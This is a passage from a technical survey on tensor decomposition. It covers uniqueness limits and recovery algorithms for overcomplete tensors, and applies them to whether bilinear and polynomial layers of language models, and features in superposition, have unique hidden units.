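4. Refine these components, subtract them from the tensor and repeat until none remain.

The program carries out the operations on the n³×n³ matrix as a series of smaller matrix products, without ever writing the matrix out. The running time is about n^6.05, or 2.5 × 10^16 steps for n = 512, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The error in each component is guaranteed to be at most about √r/n, up to logarithmic factors.

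### Exact recovery and certificates

The algorithms above return approximations. In *Exact nuclear norm, completion and decomposition for random overcomplete tensors*, Kivva and Potechin (2021) recover the exact components when the three factors of each component are independent random vectors and r is at most n^(3/2) divided by a power of log n.

Their method looks for the decomposition with the smallest total weight instead of the fewest terms. Write T as a sum of terms λ_s u_s⊗v_s⊗w_s with unit vectors and positive weights. The smallest possible sum of the weights is the nuclear norm of T. To prove that a decomposition attains it, one can exhibit a tensor Q with two properties:

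- ⟨Q, u_s⊗v_s⊗w_s⟩ = 1 for every component;
- |⟨Q, x⊗y⊗z⟩| ≤ 1 for all unit vectors x, y and z.

The first property makes ⟨Q, T⟩ equal to the sum of the weights, and the second implies that any other decomposition of T has a total weight of at least ⟨Q, T⟩. The components are thus among the highest peaks of Q, which all have the same height even when the weights in T differ enormously. Kivva and Potechin prove that for random components a suitable Q exists with high probability, and that a semidefinite programme based on sums of squares of degree four can find and verify it.

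The algorithm doesn't need r as an input. It also works with only r·n^(3/2) randomly chosen entries of T, up to logarithmic factors. Kivva and Potechin expect the same results for symmetric random components, but that case would need a separate proof.

The certificate Q proves that a decomposition of the given tensor has minimal total weight, but not that it has the fewest terms. With high probability over the choice of components, the same decomposition minimizes both, but a user with one particular tensor can verify only that the weight is minimal. When r is much larger than n, Kivva and Potechin know of no way to certify the rank of a given tensor of order three. Kruskal's condition and the algebraic algorithms can certify rank, but only for far fewer components.

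### Evidence that n^(k/2) is the limit

All of these algorithms work only up to about n^(3/2) components, while the decomposition remains unique up to the order of n². *Average-Case Complexity of Tensor Decomposition for Low-Degree Polynomials* (Wein, 2022) gives evidence that this gap is inherent. The result covers every algorithm whose output is a polynomial of limited degree in the entries of T. Such polynomials can imitate many spectral methods. For example, repeatedly multiplying a vector by a matrix approximates the matrix's leading eigenvector, and each multiplication raises the degree by a fixed amount.

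A polynomial can't return a set of components in no particular order, so Wein gives it a more definite task. The components have random entries ±1, and the first one has weight 1 + δ while all others have weight 1. The polynomial must estimate an entry of this heavier component. For tensors of odd order k with r = n^α components, Wein proves that

- if α < k/2, a polynomial of degree proportional to log n estimates the entry with an error that tends to zero;
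- if α > k/2, every polynomial of degree up to some small power of n does no better in the limit than always answering 0.

Similar results hold for even k, where the threshold equals the side length of the tensor's squarest flattening. The threshold is n^(3/2) at order three and n² at order four.

For most problems of this type, researchers prove hardness by showing that an algorithm can't tell the structured input from pure noise. That approach fails here because a polynomial of degree four can distinguish a random tensor of rank r from a Gaussian one as long as r is well below n^k. Wein instead rewrites each polynomial in the entries of T as a polynomial in the random signs of the components. Because these signs are independent, Wein can directly bound how well the polynomial can match the unknown entry.

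The case for computational hardness combines this theorem with experience from related problems. In the range where low-degree polynomials fail, nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm for finding a hidden clique in a random graph, detecting communities in a network or recovering a single component from Gaussian noise. If the same pattern holds here, decomposing a tensor with many more than n^(k/2) random components takes time exponential in some power of n.

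The theorem does not prove hardness, and Wein gives an example of an algorithm it does not cover. Suppose δ = 0.1. Every component of weight 1 contributes a whole number to each entry of T, and the heavier component contributes 1.1 or −1.1. The fractional part of each entry therefore reveals the sign of the heavier component's contribution, however large r is. This method fails if noise with a standard deviation well above 1 is added to each entry, so Wein regards the theorem as evidence only about noisy tensors. An exact algebraic algorithm for noiseless tensors might still work beyond the threshold.

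The theorem also concerns components of unequal weight, so an algorithm that requires equal weights would not contradict it. It applies only to very large n. At order three, the explicit bound requires r to be at least 513·D^7·n^(3/2), where D is the degree of the polynomial. For n = 512, this is about 5.9 million components even when D = 1, far more than a unique decomposition can have.

At order four, the search for rank-one matrices handles generic components up to a constant factor of the n² threshold, so they are no harder than random ones. At order three, algorithms for generic components handle fewer than 2n components, and Kothari and colleagues think the generic case may be fundamentally harder than the random one. Wein lists the corresponding question for the smoothed model as open.

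### Iterative fitting

People often decompose tensors by minimising the squared difference between T and a sum of rank-one terms. Alternating least squares starts from random factors, holds the second and third factors fixed and solves a linear problem for the best first factors. It then updates the second and third factors in the same way, one set at a time, and repeats the cycle. Gradient descent changes all the factors a little at each step. Alternating least squares never increases the error, and neither does gradient descent if its steps are small enough, but both can stop at a poor solution.

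For r above n, the available proofs concern close relatives of these methods. Kivva and Potechin cite a 2014 result by Anandkumar, Ge and Janzamin on a modified form of alternating least squares. For random components, this method finds the exact decomposition when r is at most Cn for a constant C. For r up to about n^(3/2), it does so only from a starting point already close to the decomposition. Hopkins and colleagues report the same division for tensor power iteration, which repeatedly replaces x by the normalised sum of the vectors ⟨a_s, x⟩²a_s, computed from T without knowing the components. When r is at most Cn, the running time is polynomial in n but exponential in C.

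A rough estimate of one step of power iteration shows why the starting point matters. If x has inner product c with a_1, the next vector contains a_1 with weight c², and the other components add a nearly random vector of length about √(3r)/n. The new inner product is about c² divided by this length, so the step brings x closer to a_1 only if c is larger than √(3r)/n. For n = 512 and r = 11,585, c must exceed 0.36. A random starting vector's largest inner product with any component is only about 0.19, so iteration from random starts would probably fail. For r = 1,000, c must exceed only 0.11, and a random start typically reaches 0.16.

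The sum-of-squares and spectral algorithms can supply the missing starting points. Ding and colleagues, for example, use power iteration to refine the components that their spectral step finds. But the guarantees for the two steps must have compatible assumptions. Kivva and Potechin point out that the theorem on alternating least squares assumes three independent factors per component, so it can't be used to refine the output of Ma and colleagues' algorithm, which is for symmetric components.

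Users who don't know r may fit more terms than necessary. This over-parameterised fitting makes a small error easier to reach, but a perfect fit no longer identifies the components. For example, in the 4×4×4 array we can replace the component 1⊗1⊗1 by two terms,

1⊗1⊗(1, 1, 0, 0) + 1⊗1⊗(0, 0, 1, 1).

These two new terms and the other four components form a six-term fit with zero error, but neither new term is a component of the array. Any tensor can be fit exactly with n² terms.

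A penalty on the total weight of the terms can remove some of this freedom. Kivva and Potechin's theorem implies that for up to about n^(3/2) random components, the perfect fit with the smallest total weight consists of the true components, even when extra terms are available. The theorem doesn't show that gradient descent finds this fit. In the example above, the penalty favours 1⊗1⊗1, which has weight 8, over the two terms that replace it, which have a total weight of 2·4·√2, or about 11.3. The penalty doesn't prevent a component from splitting into two parallel copies, because the total weight stays the same, so one has to merge parallel terms before counting them.

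### The numbers for n = 512

The figure of 11,585 for random components is less precise than the figures for generic ones, because the theorems divide n^(3/2) by an unspecified power of log n. Dividing by ln n once leaves about 1,860 components, and dividing twice leaves about 300, fewer than Jennrich's algorithm can find. The limit for Koszul–Young flattenings is also asymptotic.

The last row applies to tensors without symmetry. Most of the algorithms for random components assume symmetric tensors, for which the counting limit is 43,947.

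| Method or bound | Components for n = 512 | Assumption | Uniqueness or recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jennrich's algorithm | 512 | generic | both |
| Commuting extensions | 682 | generic | both |
| Kruskal's condition with Sivan's algorithm | 767 | generic, or any that meet the condition | both |
| Koszul–Young flattenings | just under 1,024 as an asymptotic limit; 840 from the conditions in the proof | generic | both |
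| Sum-of-squares and spectral algorithms | about 11,585, up to constants and logarithmic factors | random | recovery |
| Counting limit | 87,495 | generic | uniqueness only |

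## Hidden units of bilinear and polynomial layers as tensor components

Language models contain many small networks called multi-layer perceptrons, or MLPs. Each MLP takes a vector x of length n, computes H numbers from it in its hidden units, and adds up H output vectors weighted by these numbers. In a bilinear layer, each hidden unit multiplies two linear functions of the input, so the output is

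y = d_1(w_1·x)(v_1·x) + … + d_H(w_H·x)(v_H·x).

We call w_h and v_h the input vectors of unit h, and d_h its output vector. In *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability* (2024), Pearce, Dooms and colleagues trained a small language model with bilinear layers on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories. Each layer has n = 512 dimensions and four times as many hidden units, H = 2,048.

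### The function fixes only the symmetric part

If we multiply out the products, output a becomes the sum of B_aij x_i x_j over all i and j, where

B = d_1⊗w_1⊗v_1 + … + d_H⊗w_H⊗v_H.

The layer's weights are therefore an H-component CP decomposition of an n×n×n tensor. For generic weights this decomposition is unique, since it has 2,048 components and decompositions of a tensor this size can be unique with up to 87,494.

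However, the layer's function determines only the symmetric part of B, the tensor S with entries (B_aij + B_aji)/2. Because x_i x_j equals x_j x_i, the output depends only on the sums B_aij + B_aji. Exchanging w_h and v_h in one unit changes B but not the function, so a layer with 2,048 units can have up to 2^2,048 different tensors for the same function.

In S, each unit contributes two rank-one terms:

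½ d_h⊗w_h⊗v_h + ½ d_h⊗v_h⊗w_h.

These terms share the factor d_h, so they have the rotation problem. A single unit that computes x_1x_2 already has infinitely many decompositions into squares, since for every nonzero t

x_1x_2 = ¼(tx_1 + x_2/t)² − ¼(tx_1 − x_2/t)².

The CP decomposition of S is therefore never unique when the two input vectors of some unit are not parallel.

The solution is to keep the two terms together in the symmetric matrix Q_h = ½(w_hv_hᵀ + v_hw_hᵀ), which represents the quadratic form (w_h·x)(v_h·x). This matrix has rank two unless w_h and v_h are parallel. If S has only one decomposition into H terms of the form d_h⊗Q_h, the function determines the units, because a product of two linear functions factors in only one way, up to scale and order. When Q_h has rank two, it has one positive eigenvalue λ and one negative eigenvalue −μ. With the corresponding unit eigenvectors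 p and q, the factors are √λ p + √μ q and √λ p − √μ q.

### Block terms and matrix–vector terms

Domanov and De Lathauwer (2018), in *On uniqueness and computation of the decomposition of a tensor*, study sums of block terms, each the product of a vector and a matrix of rank L. A bilinear unit is the case L = 2. They restate two earlier theorems by De Lathauwer, which for a bilinear layer become the following:

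- If no two output vectors are parallel and all 2H input vectors are linearly independent, the decomposition is unique.
- Let k be the Kruskal rank of the output vectors, and k′ the largest number such that the input vectors of any k′ units are linearly independent. If k + 2k′ ≥ 2H + 2 and the output vectors are linearly independent, the decomposition is unique.

The first theorem requires 2H ≤ n, which allows up to 256 units for n = 512. Its accompanying version of Jennrich's algorithm combines the slices S_a, one for each output, using two sets of random weights x and y. This gives the matrices M_x = Σ_a x_a S_a and M_y = Σ_a y_a S_a. If 2H = n, the product M_x M_y⁻¹ has one eigenvalue per unit, ⟨x, d_h⟩/⟨y, d_h⟩, whose eigenspace is the plane spanned by w_h and v_h.

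In the second theorem, k is at most H and k′ is at most 256, so H can be at most 510. Domanov and De Lathauwer's own results raise this limit to n, which is 512, for generic blocks. But their generic blocks are matrices that need not be symmetric, and symmetric matrices have volume zero among these, so the theorem does not automatically cover a layer. None of the bounds they compare allows more than n units.

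Koiran and Oliveira's matrix–vector theorem covers blocks of any rank, and may also extend Koiran's algorithm. It assumes that no two of the vectors are parallel, that the column spaces of the matrices are independent, and that their row spaces are too. The rank of the tensor is then the sum of the ranks of the matrices, and no other decomposition of this type has the same total rank. For a bilinear layer, the conditions on the column and row spaces both require the 2H input vectors to be linearly independent, so the limit is again 256 units. De Lathauwer's first theorem has the same hypotheses over the real and complex numbers, but Koiran and Oliveira's holds over any field. They name the overcomplete case as a natural next question.

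### Counting the parameters

A count of parameters allows far more units. Like an ordinary rank-one term, a unit has 3n − 2 free parameters. The tensor S has n²(n + 1)/2 independent entries. For generic weights, the units can be unique only if

H(3n − 2) ≤ n²(n + 1)/2.

For n = 512, this allows 43,833 units, about 21 times as many as the TinyStories layers have.

The count is necessary but not sufficient, since some of the parameters could be redundant, as they are in defective formats. A general theorem by Blomenhofer and Casarotti (2023), in *Nondefectivity of invariant secant varieties*, rules this out for nearly all H in the range. Suppose the possible terms form an irreducible set V of dimension N in a space L, and V contains all multiples of its members. Suppose also that a group of linear maps sends V to itself, but preserves no subspace of L except zero and L itself. Then the sums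 of m generic terms have the expected dimension, mN, whenever

m ≤ dim L/N − N.

The theorem applies to bilinear layers, although Blomenhofer and Casarotti don't discuss them. L is the space of tensors that are symmetric in the two input indices, and V consists of the tensors d⊗Q where Q is a product of two linear functions. The group consists of all invertible changes of coordinates for the inputs and the outputs. With N = 3n − 2 = 1,534, the bound is 42,299 units.

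The proof tracks a_m, the dimension of the overlap between the span of m generic tangent spaces and one further generic tangent space, as m grows. This number starts at zero and never decreases. Suppose it is positive and stays the same when another tangent space joins the span. Then one can exchange the m terms for other generic terms, one at a time, without changing the overlap, so the overlap lies in the span for every generic choice of terms. The tensors that lie in all these spans form a subspace that the group preserves, and since this subspace isn't zero, it must be all of L. So once a_m is positive, it has to grow at every step until the tangent spaces fill L. It can't exceed N, so this takes at most N steps. Filling L takes at least dim L/N terms, so the first overlap can't occur until m is above dim L/N − N.

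The expected dimension implies that a generic layer has finitely many decompositions. To reduce this to one, we can use Massarenti and Mella's theorem from the discussion of counting bounds. It needs the expected dimension for one more unit than the layer has, and it requires that only finitely many terms have the same tangent space. Here each tangent space belongs to a single term. The tangent space at d⊗Q, with Q the product of w·x and v·x, consists of the tensors

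d′⊗Q + d⊗R,

where d′ is any vector and R is any quadratic form (w·x)(v′·x) + (w′·x)(v·x). Combine the output slices of all these tensors with weights u. If u is perpendicular to d, only multiples of Q remain. Otherwise the result is a space of 2n − 1 dimensions. The weights that leave only one dimension therefore identify d, and that one dimension identifies Q.

For almost all weights, the function of a bilinear layer with n = 512 determines its units as long as H is at most 42,298. As with ordinary tensors, the result carries over from complex to real weights. If a layer has 2,048 bilinear units and generic weights, any other layer with 2,048 such units that computes the same function has the same units, except that they may be reordered or rescaled and w_h and v_h may be swapped. Two training runs of such a layer that reach exactly the same generic function would therefore reach the same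 units.

The argument does not settle 1,535 values of H below the counting limit. Blomenhofer and Casarotti (2025), in *On defectivity of joins, reducible secants and Fröberg's conjecture*, explain that a theorem covering all sets of terms must leave such a gap, so closing it would require an argument specific to bilinear layers. The proof also gives no way to compute the units from the function, and the block-term algorithms work only for values of H well below 2,048.

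### Squared activations

If w_h = v_h in every unit, each unit squares a single linear function and contributes one rank-one term, d_h⊗w_h⊗w_h, so ordinary CP uniqueness applies. Each unit then has only 2n − 1 free parameters, which raises the counting limit to 65,728 for n = 512.

Blomenhofer and Casarotti treat this case explicitly, and their bound gives uniqueness for up to 64,704 units. The earlier limit of 127 for such partially symmetric tensors comes from a bound by Laface, Massarenti and Rischter. The table compares the limits for generic weights.

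| Result for n = 512 | Bilinear units | Squared units |
|---|---|---|
| Linearly independent input vectors | 256 | 512 |
| Kruskal-type conditions | 510 | 767 |
| Blomenhofer and Casarotti, with Massarenti and Mella's theorem | 42,298 | 64,704 |
| Counting limit | 43,833 | 65,728 |

Kruskal's condition also covers particular squared layers. For example, the 4×4×4 array with 2 on the diagonal and 1 elsewhere is the tensor of a layer with four outputs,

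y_a = x_a² + (x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + x_4)².

It has five squared units, one for each x_a and one for the sum, and by Kruskal's condition no other five squared units compute the same function.

### Weights for which uniqueness fails

The same function does not have unique units if we allow bilinear ones. In the example, we can replace the units for x_1² and x_2², which have output vectors e_1 and e_2, with two other units. One computes (x_1 − x_2)(x_1 + x_2) and has the output vector (4, 1, 0, 0)/3. The other computes (x_1 − 2x_2)(x_1 + 2x_2) and has the output vector (−1, −1, 0, 0)/3. Together they contribute x_1² to the first output and x_2² to the second, just as the original units do. This doesn't contradict the generic theorem, because squared layers form a set of volume zero among bilinear layers.

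Two units are enough to make a bilinear layer non-unique in any of these cases:

- Their output vectors are parallel. For example, x_1x_2 + x_3x_4 also equals x_1(x_2 + tx_3) + x_3(x_4 − tx_1) for every t.
- They share an input vector, up to scale. The common factor w·x then multiplies a sum of two matrix terms, d_1⊗v_1 + d_2⊗v_2, which has the rotation problem.
- All four input vectors lie in one plane. Every quadratic form on a plane has rank at most two, so mixtures of the two forms can again be products of two linear functions. The squared units in the example are a case of this.

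With the weights of a trained layer, one can check these conditions for each pair of units. A layer with 2,048 units has about 2.1 million pairs. Passing the check does not prove uniqueness, because larger groups of units can also have alternatives. A stronger test is to compute the rank of the matrix whose columns span the tangent spaces at the layer's own units. If the rank is H(3n − 2), every small change to the weights changes the function, except rescaling within units. Even then, there could be a second decomposition far from the first. The test would also take a lot of compute for a TinyStories layer, whose matrix has 3.1 million columns and 67 million rows.

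### Deep polynomial networks

When several layers follow each other, the function has a higher degree and only the final output can be observed. *Identifiability of Deep Polynomial Neural Networks* (Usevich, Borsoi and colleagues, 2025) studies networks in which layer l multiplies its input by a matrix, then raises each of the resulting d_l numbers to the power r_l. A final matrix produces the output. These networks have no products of two different linear functions, no connections that skip layers and no attention layers, which language models use to combine information from different words.

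Reordering the units of a layer, or rescaling a unit and compensating in the next layer, does not change the function the network computes. Usevich and colleagues call an architecture globally identifiable if, for almost all weights, these are the only changes that leave the function the same. They call it finitely identifiable if almost every function it computes comes from only finitely many sets of weights, apart from such changes.

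With one hidden layer of H units and power r, the weights form a decomposition of order r + 1 with components d_h⊗w_h⊗…⊗w_h. The version of Kruskal's condition for this order is

k_D + r·k_W ≥ 2H + r,

where k_D and k_W are the Kruskal ranks of the output and input vectors. For generic weights and a network with n inputs and p outputs, this becomes

r ≥ (2H − min(p, H))/(min(n, H) − 1).

If n = p = 512, squared units satisfy the condition up to H = 767. With 2,048 units, the power must be at least 8 to satisfy it. The limit for squared units is also 767 when each unit has a bias, a constant added before squaring, because the bias is the weight on an additional input that always equals 1.

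According to the main theorem, a deep network is finitely identifiable if a corresponding shallow network is finitely identifiable for every hidden layer l. The shallow network for layer l has d_l hidden units, the same power r_l, and as many outputs as the next layer has units. Its number of inputs is the smallest width among all layers before l, including the deep network's input. A narrow layer therefore restricts every later layer, even if the layers in between are wide.

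The proof adds one layer at a time. It computes the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the output with respect to the last matrix and the polynomials that enter the last power. For one special choice of the earlier weights, this Jacobian inherits the largest possible rank from a shallow network. The rank is then maximal for almost all weights, so the last step loses no parameters. Applying Kruskal's condition to each shallow network then gives explicit limits:

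- If the widths never increase, squaring is enough in every layer. With only one output, the last power must be at least 3.
- If the widths decrease to b and then never decrease again, a later hidden layer with power r can have up to r(b − 1) units. For b = 512 and squares, this is 1,022.
- For any widths of at least 2, the network is finitely identifiable if every power r_l is at least 2d_l − 1.

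The first of these results settles a conjecture from earlier work on polynomial networks. Usevich and colleagues also give an inherent limit on widening. A layer of squares that follows a layer of width m can't have more than m(m + 1)/2 units, because only that many quadratic forms in m variables can be linearly independent. For m = 512, the limit is 131,328 units.

Shallow networks can meet the requirement without satisfying Kruskal's condition, and Usevich and colleagues point out that stronger uniqueness theorems would improve their limits. Blomenhofer and Casarotti's bound for squares improves them, and it covers a shallow network with 512 inputs, 2,048 hidden units and either 512 or 2,048 outputs. The main theorem then implies that a deep network of squares with 512 inputs, 512 outputs and 2,048 units in every hidden layer is finitely identifiable at any depth, even though it does not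 satisfy Kruskal's condition.

For deep networks, the theorem guarantees only finitely many sets of weights, and Usevich and colleagues leave global identifiability as a conjecture. They show that it can fail for special weights even when each pair of successive layers is unique by itself. In their example, two networks with different hidden units both compute the outputs (x_1² + x_2²)² and (x_1² − x_2²)². The first network squares x_1 and x_2, takes the sum and difference of the results, and squares these. The second squares x_1 + x_2 and x_1 − x_2, combines the results to form x_1² + x_2² and 2x_1x_2, and squares these. It then computes the second output as the difference (x_1² + x_2²)² − (2x_1x_2)².

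### What researchers have decomposed in trained layers

In experiments on trained bilinear layers, researchers have used a simpler decomposition. Pearce, Dooms and Rigg (2024), in *Weight-based Decomposition*, choose an output direction u, such as the direction that raises an image classifier's score for the digit 3. They compute the matrix Q_u = ⟨u, d_1⟩Q_1 + … + ⟨u, d_H⟩Q_H and its eigenvectors p_1, …, p_n, which gives

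u·y = λ_1(p_1·x)² + … + λ_n(p_n·x)².

This formula is exact, and dropping the terms with small eigenvalues shortens it. But the eigenvectors of a symmetric matrix are orthogonal even when the vectors that define the layer's units are not. In the 4×4×4 example, the first output is x_1² + (x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + x_4)², built from the vectors e_1 and (1, 1, 1, 1). The two eigenvectors with nonzero eigenvalues are multiples of (4.3, 3.3, 3.3, 3.3) and (0.7, −0.3, −0.3, −0.3), so each is a mixture of e_1 and (1, 1, 1, 1).

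Combining the eigenvectors for n independent output directions gives a CP decomposition of the whole tensor, but with up to n² terms. For n = 512, the maximum is 262,144, four times the counting limit for squared units. Many of the terms also share an output vector. This decomposition is therefore one of infinitely many, and it depends on the chosen output directions.

Pearce, Dooms and Rigg tested the method on classifiers with one or two bilinear layers. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images, keeping ten eigenvectors per digit lowered a one-layer model's accuracy by less than one percentage point. Many of the leading eigenvectors looked like the digit or part of it. Models of the same size trained from different random starting weights had similar leading eigenvectors, with cosine similarities of around 0.9. The researchers decomposed two layers by using each eigenvector of the second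 layer as an output direction for the first. The number of eigenvectors grows exponentially with depth, so the procedure is impractical for large models. Some eigenvectors also combined several patterns, such as strokes of the digit 1 with different slopes.

The later paper, by Pearce and colleagues, includes a test with a known answer. A classifier had learned to distinguish images resembling a fixed target from images resembling the target's negative. The decomposition consistently gave one large positive eigenvalue, and its eigenvector alone was enough to perform the task.

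For language models, they took the output directions from sparse autoencoders, networks trained to represent a model's activations as combinations of a few directions from a large learned set. The models were the six-layer TinyStories model and two larger models trained on web text, with 162 and 335 million parameters. On inputs where an output direction was active, a single eigenvector predicted that direction's activation with an average correlation of about 0.65. With two eigenvectors, the correlation was above 0.75 for most directions.

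These correlations depend heavily on the autoencoder. When Pearce and colleagues trained one for 16 times as long, the mean correlation for two eigenvectors rose from 0.17 to 0.59, while the error in reconstructing the activations fell only from 0.17 to 0.15. The low rank therefore depends on the chosen directions as well as the layer.

One direction in the TinyStories model, described in the paper as cherry-picked, is active when a negation such as "not" comes with a negative sentiment, and it makes positive words more likely. Its matrix has one large positive eigenvalue, 0.62, and one large negative one, −0.66. A quadratic form whose only nonzero eigenvalues are one positive and one negative is a product of two linear functions, so the part of the computation given by these two eigenvectors has the same form as a single bilinear unit. The two linear factors are almost orthogonal because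 the eigenvalues are nearly equal in magnitude. The activation predicted from these two eigenvectors alone had a correlation of 0.66 with the true one, or 0.76 on inputs where the direction was active.

Pearce and colleagues expect orthogonality to make the eigenvectors harder to interpret when many eigenvalues are large. They suggest decomposing the tensor with sparse dictionary learning, which does not require orthogonal vectors.

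### Gated layers

Most current language models use gated layers that are not exactly polynomial. In the common SwiGLU design, a hidden unit multiplies w·x by σ(v·x), where σ(z) = z/(1 + e^(−βz)) and β is usually 1. With β = 0, σ(z) is z/2, and the layer is bilinear. For any other β, no tensor of finite order can represent the layer exactly.

The tensor of a bilinear layer does appear in the function's Taylor series. For β = 1 and small inputs, a unit computes

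½(w·x)(v·x) + ¼(w·x)(v·x)² + …,

so the quadratic part of the layer's function is half that of a bilinear layer with the same weights. For generic weights, the exact function near x = 0 therefore determines the units up to the same H as in the bilinear case. The inputs that a trained layer receives need not be anywhere near zero, however, and the quadratic part may be a poor approximation for them.

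Models also perform only slightly worse without the gate's nonlinearity. In Pearce and colleagues' tests with a six-layer model on TinyStories, SwiGLU needed about 6 per cent fewer passes through the data to reach the same loss as bilinear layers, but the two performed almost equally for the same training time. They also converted TinyLlama, a pretrained model with 1.1 billion parameters, by lowering β to zero over 120 million tokens of text and then training on another 280 million. The converted model's loss was about 0.05 higher than that of a copy that kept the nonlinearity during the same additional training, and the gap was still shrinking when training ended.

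## Features in superposition: when they are the unique components

Researchers trying to explain a neural network's computation often describe its activations in terms of features, which are properties of the input such as "this text is in French". In the simplest picture, each feature s has a direction u_s, and the activation vector is f_1u_1 + … + f_ru_r, where f_s is the feature's value on the current input. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) used the term superposition for such representations when they have more features than dimensions. At most n directions in n dimensions can be orthogonal to each other, so some of the feature directions overlap.

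"Toy Models of Superposition" describes small networks trained to compress feature values and then reconstruct them with a ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. With five features and two dimensions, the result depended on how often the features were active. When they were active most of the time, the network kept only the two most important ones. When each feature was zero on 80 per cent of inputs, the network stored four features as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it stored all five as a pentagon. If only the first feature of a regular pentagon is active, with value 1, the inner products with the five directions are 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. The ReLU removes the negative numbers. Subtracting 0.31 before applying the ReLU also removes the two values of 0.31, but it reduces the active feature's value to 0.69.

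Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear how far these results carry over to real networks, and the evidence from language models is still indirect. A neuron that responds to several unrelated properties does not prove superposition, because orthogonal feature directions that don't line up with the neurons have the same effect. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts features as superposed only if their directions overlap and a single decoder of a stated type can recover each feature's value within a stated error. The survey covers one quantitative test. A toy model with strong superposition predicts that a network's loss falls in proportion to 1/n, and a fit to open language models gave an exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04 instead of 1. That fit treats tokens as features and examines only the models' final matrix, so it does not identify what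 causes loss elsewhere in the network. Other studies have found features that vary along curves or need several dimensions, which a single direction can't describe.

### The favourable case

Activations that are sums of feature directions do not determine those directions. If we place many activation vectors side by side in a matrix, it equals a matrix of directions times a matrix of feature values, and this product has the rotation problem. A layer that multiplies can remove this freedom. Suppose the layer reads each feature with the inner product u_s·x, squares it and writes the result in an output direction o_s:

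y = o_1(u_1·x)² + … + o_r(u_r·x)².

Each feature then contributes its own term, o_s⊗u_s⊗u_s, to the layer's tensor. When n = 512 and the directions are generic, the decomposition is unique for up to 64,704 features, about 126 per dimension. The squared layer of the 4×4×4 array is a small example, with five features in four dimensions.

Liu (2025), in *Provably Extracting the Features from a General Superposition*, reaches a similar conclusion for other nonlinear functions. The theorem covers sums σ_1(u_1·x) + … + σ_r(u_r·x), where each σ_s can be a different function of one variable. The Fourier transform of σ_s(u_s·x) is zero except on the line through the origin in the direction u_s. The transform of the sum therefore lies on r lines, which stay separate even when r is much larger than n. Liu's algorithm queries the function at chosen inputs, measures how much of the transform lies in different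 regions and narrows its search to the lines. It recovers every direction whose σ_s is not nearly linear. The number of queries is polynomial in n, r and the required accuracy, and depends on how close together the directions are.

Liu assumes that the slope of each σ_s is bounded, which excludes polynomials of degree two or more. The Fourier transform of a polynomial is concentrated at the origin, where all the lines meet. For a layer of squares with only one output, the rotation problem can make the directions impossible to recover. Recovering directions in polynomial layers therefore depends on the tensor theorems, and features in a trained layer can violate their assumptions in several ways.

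### More features than hidden units

A decomposition with more terms than the rank is never unique, because we can split the terms of a shorter decomposition in many ways. A layer with H hidden units that square their inputs has a tensor of rank at most H, so its features can't be the unique components if they outnumber its hidden units. They can still outnumber its dimensions. The TinyStories layers have 512 dimensions and 2,048 hidden units, so this limit would allow up to four features per dimension.

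The limit is slightly different if the units are bilinear and the features are squares. Consider a layer with the outputs

y_1 = x_1² − x_3² and y_2 = x_2² − x_3².

Two bilinear units can compute the layer with outputs x_1² − x_3² and x_2² − x_3², since each output is a product of two linear functions. For example, x_1² − x_3² = (x_1 − x_3)(x_1 + x_3). Written as a sum of squares, the layer has three terms, with input vectors e_1, e_2 and e_3 and output vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1). The input vectors are linearly independent and no two output vectors are parallel, so these three squares are unique by Jennrich's theorem. The two bilinear units are not unique, because the difference of the outputs, x_1² − x_2², is also a product of two linear functions, and any two of the three products are enough to compute the layer.

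In general, a bilinear unit is a difference of two squares with the same output vector, so H units give a tensor of rank at most 2H. A decomposition into exactly 2H squares would contain pairs that share an output vector, so it could not be unique. A unique decomposition of a bilinear layer can therefore have at most 2H − 1 squared features, or 4,095 for the TinyStories layers.

### Features that take part in several interactions

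In the favourable case, each feature has one term to itself. But a bilinear layer can multiply one feature by several others. For example, a feature for negation might combine with one feature for praise and another for certainty, to handle "not good" and "not sure". If e_1, e_2 and e_3 are the directions for negation, praise and certainty, the two interactions give the terms

o_1⊗e_1⊗e_2 + o_2⊗e_1⊗e_3.

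Both terms contain e_1, so the rest of the sum is the matrix o_1e_2ᵀ + o_2e_3ᵀ, which we can factorise in other ways. One of them is

½(o_1 + o_2)⊗e_1⊗(e_2 + e_3) + ½(o_1 − o_2)⊗e_1⊗(e_2 − e_3).

Multiplying this out gives the original two terms. The layer's function therefore determines the negation feature but does not distinguish praise and certainty from their sum and difference. If a feature interacts with k others, and their directions and the output vectors are linearly independent, the alternatives form a family with k² − k free parameters, or 90 when k = 10.

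Theorems about generic factors exclude such cases because generic factors are never parallel, and the subset condition in Sivan's algorithm rules out any shared factor. In a trained layer, however, we expect useful features to occur in many interactions. Slight differences between the copies of e_1 in the two terms would make the decomposition unique again, but hard to compute. If the copies differ by a small angle ε, an error of size δ in the tensor can change the recovered factors by about δ/ε.

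### Directions in special positions

Training can also arrange features in regular patterns, such as the pentagon. To see what uniqueness requires in that case, suppose a layer with one output raises each inner product to the power k:

y = (u_1·x)^k + … + (u_5·x)^k.

If x has length 1 and angle θ, the terms are the k-th powers of cos(θ − 72°), cos(θ − 144°) and so on. The k-th power of a cosine is a combination of cosines of multiples of the angle, where the multiples are at most k and are even if k is even. Summing over five equally spaced angles cancels every cosine whose multiple is not divisible by 5. For k = 8, the multiples are 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8, so only the constant remains. The output is 175/128 times the eighth power of the length of x, and rotating the pentagon does not change it.

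With k = 9, the five directions are unique. If five other ninth powers, with any weights, had the same sum, subtracting one sum from the other would give a linear relation among the ninth powers of at most ten linear functions of two variables, no two of them proportional. A polynomial of degree 9 in two variables has ten coefficients, and the coefficients of ten such powers form a Vandermonde matrix with nonzero determinant, so the powers are linearly independent and no such relation exists. The same argument works for any five directions in a plane. At degree 8, five directions and five weights make ten unknowns for nine coefficients, so infinitely many decompositions exist. For two inputs, five hidden units and one output, the Kruskal-type condition of Usevich and colleagues also gives degree 9, as does the subset condition that Sivan uses for higher-order tensors.

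Elhage and colleagues also found other shapes, though they consider the detailed classification tentative. The table gives the lowest power at which the directions in each shape are unique, first for a layer with one output and then for a layer whose output vectors are linearly independent. Kruskal's condition guarantees uniqueness at these powers and above, and other decompositions exist at the next lower power.

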